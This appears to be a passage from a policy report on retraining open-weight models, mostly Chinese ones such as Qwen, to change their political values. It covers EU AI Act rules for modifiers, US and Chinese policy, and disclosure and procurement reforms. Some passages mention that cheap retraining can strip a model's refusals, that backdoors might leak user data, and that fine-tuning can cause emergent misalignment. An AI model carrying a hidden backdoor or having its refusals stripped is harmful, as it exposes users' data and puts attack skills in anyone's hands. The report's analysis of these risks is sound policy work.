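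Safety was one reason for these decisions. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that CrowdStrike had found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. They also report that Beijing had proposed export restrictions on AI tools capable of serious attacks. Alibaba may also have had a commercial reason to withhold its best model, since it charges for access.

The evidence that filtering made these models safer comes mostly from the companies. Tencent's specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign that it gave more help with breaking into software. Publishing the promised safety report would be unusual. Kiến Thức cites a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that leading Chinese developers had published safety results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models.

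How long the companies' limits last after release will depend partly on whether they removed attack material from pretraining or only from later training. Security experts cited in Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4* warn that users can remove the protections built into downloadable models. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack material balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect".

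Filtering out attack material does nothing to prevent people from changing a model's values. Once Tencent releases Hy4's weights, anyone with enough computing power can try to change its political answers. Only Alibaba can retrain Qwen4-Max, so customers who want different values have to rely on prompts or choose a smaller model.

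## What would cheap value adaptation change in the rules for open-weight models?

Governments worry that an open-weight model spreads its maker's values to its users and gives dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, to anyone who downloads it. Cheap value adaptation eases the worry about values, because a buyer who dislikes a model's political answers can change them for tens of thousands of dollars. It doesn't ease the worry about abilities, because an attacker can use the same kind of cheap retraining to remove the model's refusals while keeping all its skills.

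A rule written for one of these problems may be useless for the other. A label warning that a model repeats Beijing's position on Xinjiang would help a school choose a different model, but it wouldn't hinder a hacker. Filtering attack techniques out of the training data might hinder the hacker, but it wouldn't change the model's answers about Xinjiang.

Hidden security flaws belong to neither group. American officials fear that Chinese models contain backdoors that could leak users' information, although Semafor reports that nobody has produced solid evidence of this. Retraining a model to change its political answers could leave a backdoor in place.

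### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act imposes duties on providers but doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the EU AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models). The Commission's practical indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

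Modifiers who don't know the original figure and can't estimate it instead use a fixed limit of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

The Commission made the main test relative so that it would treat small and large models alike. With the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token, the number of parameters cancels out:

(6 × P × D_change) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_change / D_original

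A modifier therefore becomes a provider if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Arete-27B's training took about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. The table compares this with each limit. The first row assumes that Alibaba pretrained Qwen3.8-27B on 36 trillion tokens, the same number it used for Qwen3.

| Which limit applies | Limit in operations | Multiple of Arete's training |
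|---|---|---|
| One third of the original training | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | About 114,000 |
| Original unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 200,000 |
| Original unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | About 2,000 |

To reach the lowest limit, Nous would have had to train on about 206 billion tokens, more than four times as many as Olmo 3's developers used for all their post-training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. In the guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and says the test is mainly meant for the future.

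The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act that summer through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments, lists no change to the rules for modifiers. (It gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the Commission's text carries the date 18 July 2025.)

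Even if Nous had crossed the limit, the Act would have required it to disclose little about Arete's values. A modifier's duties cover only the modification. For a model without systemic risk under a free and open-source licence, the modifier needs only a copyright policy and a public summary of the new training data. A reader might guess the intended values from that summary, but the modifier wouldn't have to state them. A modifier who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk has much heavier duties, including evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

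### How the test treats transferred fine-tunes

Adding an existing diff vector to a 27-billion-parameter model takes 27 billion additions and no training. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to updating the weights, so copying a fine-tune this way would presumably add almost nothing to the total.

For models with systemic risk, the count also includes the computing used to train any existing weights combined into the new model. For a diff vector, this might mean only the computing that produced the original adjustment. But the vector is the difference between two complete models, so a strict reader could also count the older model's entire pretraining, and simply adding the vector to a new model might then exceed the one-third limit. The Commission probably didn't intend the strict reading, since the passage is about merging models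 and doesn't mention diff vectors.

Correcting the logits may fall outside the count. The Commission excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, from it. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission, also points out that sampling a model's output differently doesn't directly modify the model. A ministry could therefore change most of a model's political answers without the change legally counting as a modification.

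### Other routes to legal responsibility

Separate rules apply to AI systems with high-risk uses, including some in education and employment. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, however little computing the change takes. Retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the original provider hadn't planned for it when assessing the system and the retraining either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose.

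The Omnibus postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education. Mayer Brown describes draft guidance under which a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for everything and does not rule out high-risk uses. A company selling a value-adapted assistant to schools would therefore benefit from stating whether the assistant is meant for grading exams.

Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the name a company gives a model should also affect whether the company takes on the provider's duties. If a company called Prompt offers someone else's model as "PromptCompany-GPT", it benefits from the trust in its own name and should take on those duties. It could avoid them by choosing an unrelated name such as "UnicornGPT". This is their reading of the Act by analogy, and the Commission's guidelines for modifiers contain no such rule.

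They also argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability law. Someone who uses less compute than the Commission's limit to modify a model may still have to pay for some kinds of harm the altered model causes.

### Is compute the right test for a change of values?

The amount of compute used to retrain a model is a poor measure of how much its values have changed. Arete's training was tiny by the Commission's standard, yet it removed nearly all the propaganda that Nous's test could detect. Hacker and Holweg object that fine-tuning on very little data can also cause emergent misalignment. They warn that if the Act's duties applied only to original developers, someone could retrain a systemic-risk model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result. A compute threshold leaves much the same gap, because such a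 small retraining never reaches it.

Their alternative keeps the compute limit but adds a "consequence scan", a structured check for new risks such as discrimination, false information or help with weapons. If the scan finds a major risk, whoever modified the model counts as a provider, even if the modification used less compute than the limit. This would catch the hate-speech model. The scan is less useful for political positions, because people disagree about which changes are risks. A Chinese regulator scanning Arete would presumably find that the risk had increased, while Nous would say it had decreased.

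Pacchiardi and colleagues would measure behaviour directly by putting the same questions to the original and the modified model. One of their measures, CAPA, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models agree, and c_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A result of 1 means identical choices, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

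Suppose both models answer 80 per cent of a set of four-option knowledge questions correctly and choose the same option 95 per cent of the time (invented figures). By chance, both would be right 64 per cent of the time and would share a wrong answer 1.3 per cent of the time. Agreement corrected for chance is (0.95 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.86, so the models look very similar. Now suppose each answers "yes" to half of 100 political questions and they agree on only 40. Chance agreement is 50 per cent, so the corrected figure is (0.4 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −0.2.

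The same two models therefore agree almost completely on one test and less often than chance on the other. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the questions. CAPA also requires every question to have a correct answer, which contested questions may not have. The political example uses a related measure, Cohen's kappa, which doesn't require correct answers.

The study leaves policymakers to decide how large a difference makes a new model. According to the study, the amount of computing used in training could be a cheaper substitute for testing, but only after experiments have shown how well it predicts changes in behaviour. That relationship would differ between training methods, since LoRA can produce a given change with less computing than full fine-tuning.

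Lowering the compute limit enough to cover Arete would be a mistake, because it would also impose duties that have little to do with values on many companies that teach a model their product catalogue. A legal test for value change would also treat the original developer's answers as normal and any departure from them as suspect. This is a problem when the original model denies well-documented abuses, because its answers are the ones that should be suspect.

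### The American debate over Chinese models

The United States had no settled policy on Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2026. In July, Semafor described an active debate inside the Trump administration. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the discussion in Washington had turned to banning open-weight models by country of origin or requiring country-of-origin labels.

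They also report that the US government had no legal means of controlling published weights. A federal rule from January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights. The government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect and had not replaced it by August 2026.

Opponents of a ban use the retraining evidence to argue that a slant in a raw model needn't reach the public. Jane Horvath, a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn, told Semafor that CTGT's findings call into question whether a ban makes sense, and compared the models to raw materials. CTGT's experiment doesn't fit this argument well, because CTGT trained an American model on DeepSeek's answers, and in a similar experiment by Conmy, false denials did carry over. Horvath's argument would be better supported by the results from Nous and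 others, who measured a drop in slanted answers after Qwen models were retrained.

Supporters of restrictions can reply that retraining helps only if people use the retrained models. According to CTGT's founder, officials mainly fear that widespread use of Chinese models could gradually move American opinion towards Beijing's. That risk depends on how many people talk to unaltered models, and nobody has reliable figures. The retraining evidence is therefore a good argument against banning companies from adapting Chinese models, but it does little to show that the public shouldn't be warned about the originals.

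Semafor adds in its commentary that if people can easily strip out censorship, they can strip out other guardrails too. This is a serious concern when models have dangerous abilities, but it applies equally to American open-weight models, so it supports limits on what developers in any country release. Banning American companies from using Qwen would also do little to stop attackers who already have the weights.

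A country-of-origin label would be hard to apply. Arete has Chinese weights, an American developer and training examples from an American teacher model. Labelling it Chinese would mislead buyers about its political answers, while labelling it American would hide the possibility that it has kept other behaviors from Qwen, such as writing less secure code for some clients. A list of the models and training data used to make it would be more informative than a label naming one country.

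The uncertainty already affects buyers. CTGT's founder told Semafor that companies in regulated industries are "stuck in paralysis" because they can't get such models approved. Critics also attacked Cursor, which makes programming tools, for building a model on Moonshot's Kimi.

State laws on frontier models (the most powerful models) hardly affect value adaptation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Later fine-tuning by the same developer counts towards the total. An adaptation like Arete's is almost six million times too small to reach that threshold by itself. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

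### China's content rules and export plans

China regulates a model's values mainly through the services that Chinese people use. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They exempt developers who don't offer such a service. A company that sells to the Chinese public has to train its model to comply, and may then publish the same weights for the rest of the world. The measures don't stop someone abroad from retraining those weights, but anyone who offered Arete to the public in China would have to meet the same standard as Alibaba.

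The emerging Chinese policy on releasing weights is about abilities instead. Cheung and Wang describe growing support for "tiered governance", which in one scholar's proposal to a court roundtable in May 2026 would work as follows:

- developers could release basic and general-purpose technology after filing it with the government;
- frontier technology would need a security assessment and would come under export controls;
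- technology central to national security would generally stay closed.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, including any that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the tiered approach to the general public. The approach was not yet law when Cheung and Wang described it in August, but officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

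In October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks or threaten military targets. Ding and Anderson write that "world-leading" language models could also face limits on use abroad. In November, they still described the proposal as a draft.

If the ministry adopts the limits on leading models, people who adapt Chinese models will have fewer new ones to work with. They can keep the Qwen versions they already have, so they would have less maintenance to do, but only because their models would be getting older.

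None of this suggests that Beijing expects foreigners to keep the political answers in Chinese models. Cheung and Wang attribute Beijing's support for open weights largely to a shortage of computing power and to the benefits for Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their chips to a published model. They also quote a law professor, Zhang Huibin, who argues that countries receiving open models will "naturally accept" China's technical standards and governance norms. Value adaptation doesn't remove that influence, because a country could retrain every political answer in Qwen and still depend on Chinese software, chips and future releases.

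### Governments that adapt foreign models

Cheung and Wang report that Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Qwen. More governments may do the same, since 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, and it mainly offers them access to Chinese models. Adapting a foreign model is a realistic way for a small country to get one that reflects local law, languages and moral views.

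A government can use the same methods to restrict speech. A first adaptation costs about $49,000 by the earlier estimates, whether the training examples describe a massacre accurately or teach the model to deny it. In one training run, a ministry could remove Beijing's line on Xinjiang and add its own line on a domestic protest. Citizens might welcome the first change without ever noticing the second.

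Few cases outside China have been documented, and there is little reporting on them. The restricted version of ChatGPT that the United Arab Emirates reportedly uses depends on OpenAI's cooperation. With an open-weight model, a government can make the changes itself, so no company can refuse the work or reveal that it happened.

Cheap adaptation therefore moves the choice of values from the original developer to whoever controls the version that people use, which doesn't favour free expression in general. If citizens can still download the original or other people's derivatives, a newspaper or university can compare the official model's answers with those of the other versions. A government that also blocked those downloads would remove the easiest way to expose the official model's slant.

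### Disclosure and independent tests

The easiest reform would be a standard statement of what a developer set out to change. It should list the exact starting model, the training method, the intended values, the test questions and who graded the answers, and include results from before and after the change. This would improve on current practice, since four of the six altered releases compared earlier in this report don't identify the grader.

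Hacker and Holweg propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, which could include such statements. But a censor could also use a public register of models' political positions to choose which ones to block. A legal duty should therefore cover companies that sell altered models and public bodies that use them, but not hobbyists or dissidents. It should also be limited to changes the developer intended or discovered, because even training on mathematics can shift a model's values slightly.

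Hacker and Holweg suggest that the original developer test the starting model in general use and that the modifier test the new version in the setting where people will use it. Keeping a copy of the starting model lets investigators trace a fault, because if the original gives the same bad answer, the modifier didn't cause it.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* found that a full audit of a fine-tuning recipe like its own takes only minutes to hours of computing, and concluded that access matters more than computing power. Auditors can download an open-weight derivative, but they need the operator's cooperation when the adapter or helper model stays on a private server. The cost estimates earlier in this report suggest that a political test also needs a good deal of human labour and costs about $20,000 to build.

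The AI Act requires high-risk systems to declare their accuracy. The same researchers argue that this declaration should describe the training recipe, because the accuracy of one trained version doesn't describe the next. For value adaptation, this means a certificate should not automatically carry over when a developer retrains the model or transfers its fine-tune.

A government shouldn't decide which political answers pass. Independent testers could publish the answers and their grading instructions, and let buyers judge. Ideally, they would include graders with different politics and keep some questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

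### Signed adapters and public procurement

A digital signature would let users check where an adapter came from. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the secret key's owner signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A school could use this to verify that the adapter it installed came from the education ministry.

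The signature does not prove how the adapter behaves, and the same adapter can behave differently on another model. The signed package should therefore include the starting model's fingerprint and the results of tests on the combination. Translating the adapter to a new model, or compressing the model, would then require a new signature. That is inconvenient, but someone would have to decide whether to repeat the tests. For a model corrected as it generates text, the package would have to cover the helper models and the strength of the correction.

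Public procurement is the best place to start, because a government can set conditions for what it buys without restricting what anyone else publishes. A school authority could require a value statement, independent test results and permission to run its own tests. It should also agree in advance what an updated model has to achieve. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* cites a useful precedent in non-binding guidance from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US. The guidance recommends recording a modification that fails its acceptance criteria but not installing it. By the earlier estimate, repeating the value test for each new model would cost about $3,100.

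Governments can also use procurement to impose their politics. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so its standard of neutrality was politically contested. A school authority could reduce this danger by publishing the exact questions and grading instructions it uses to test whether a model meets its conditions, so that parents and rival parties can challenge them before it signs the contract.
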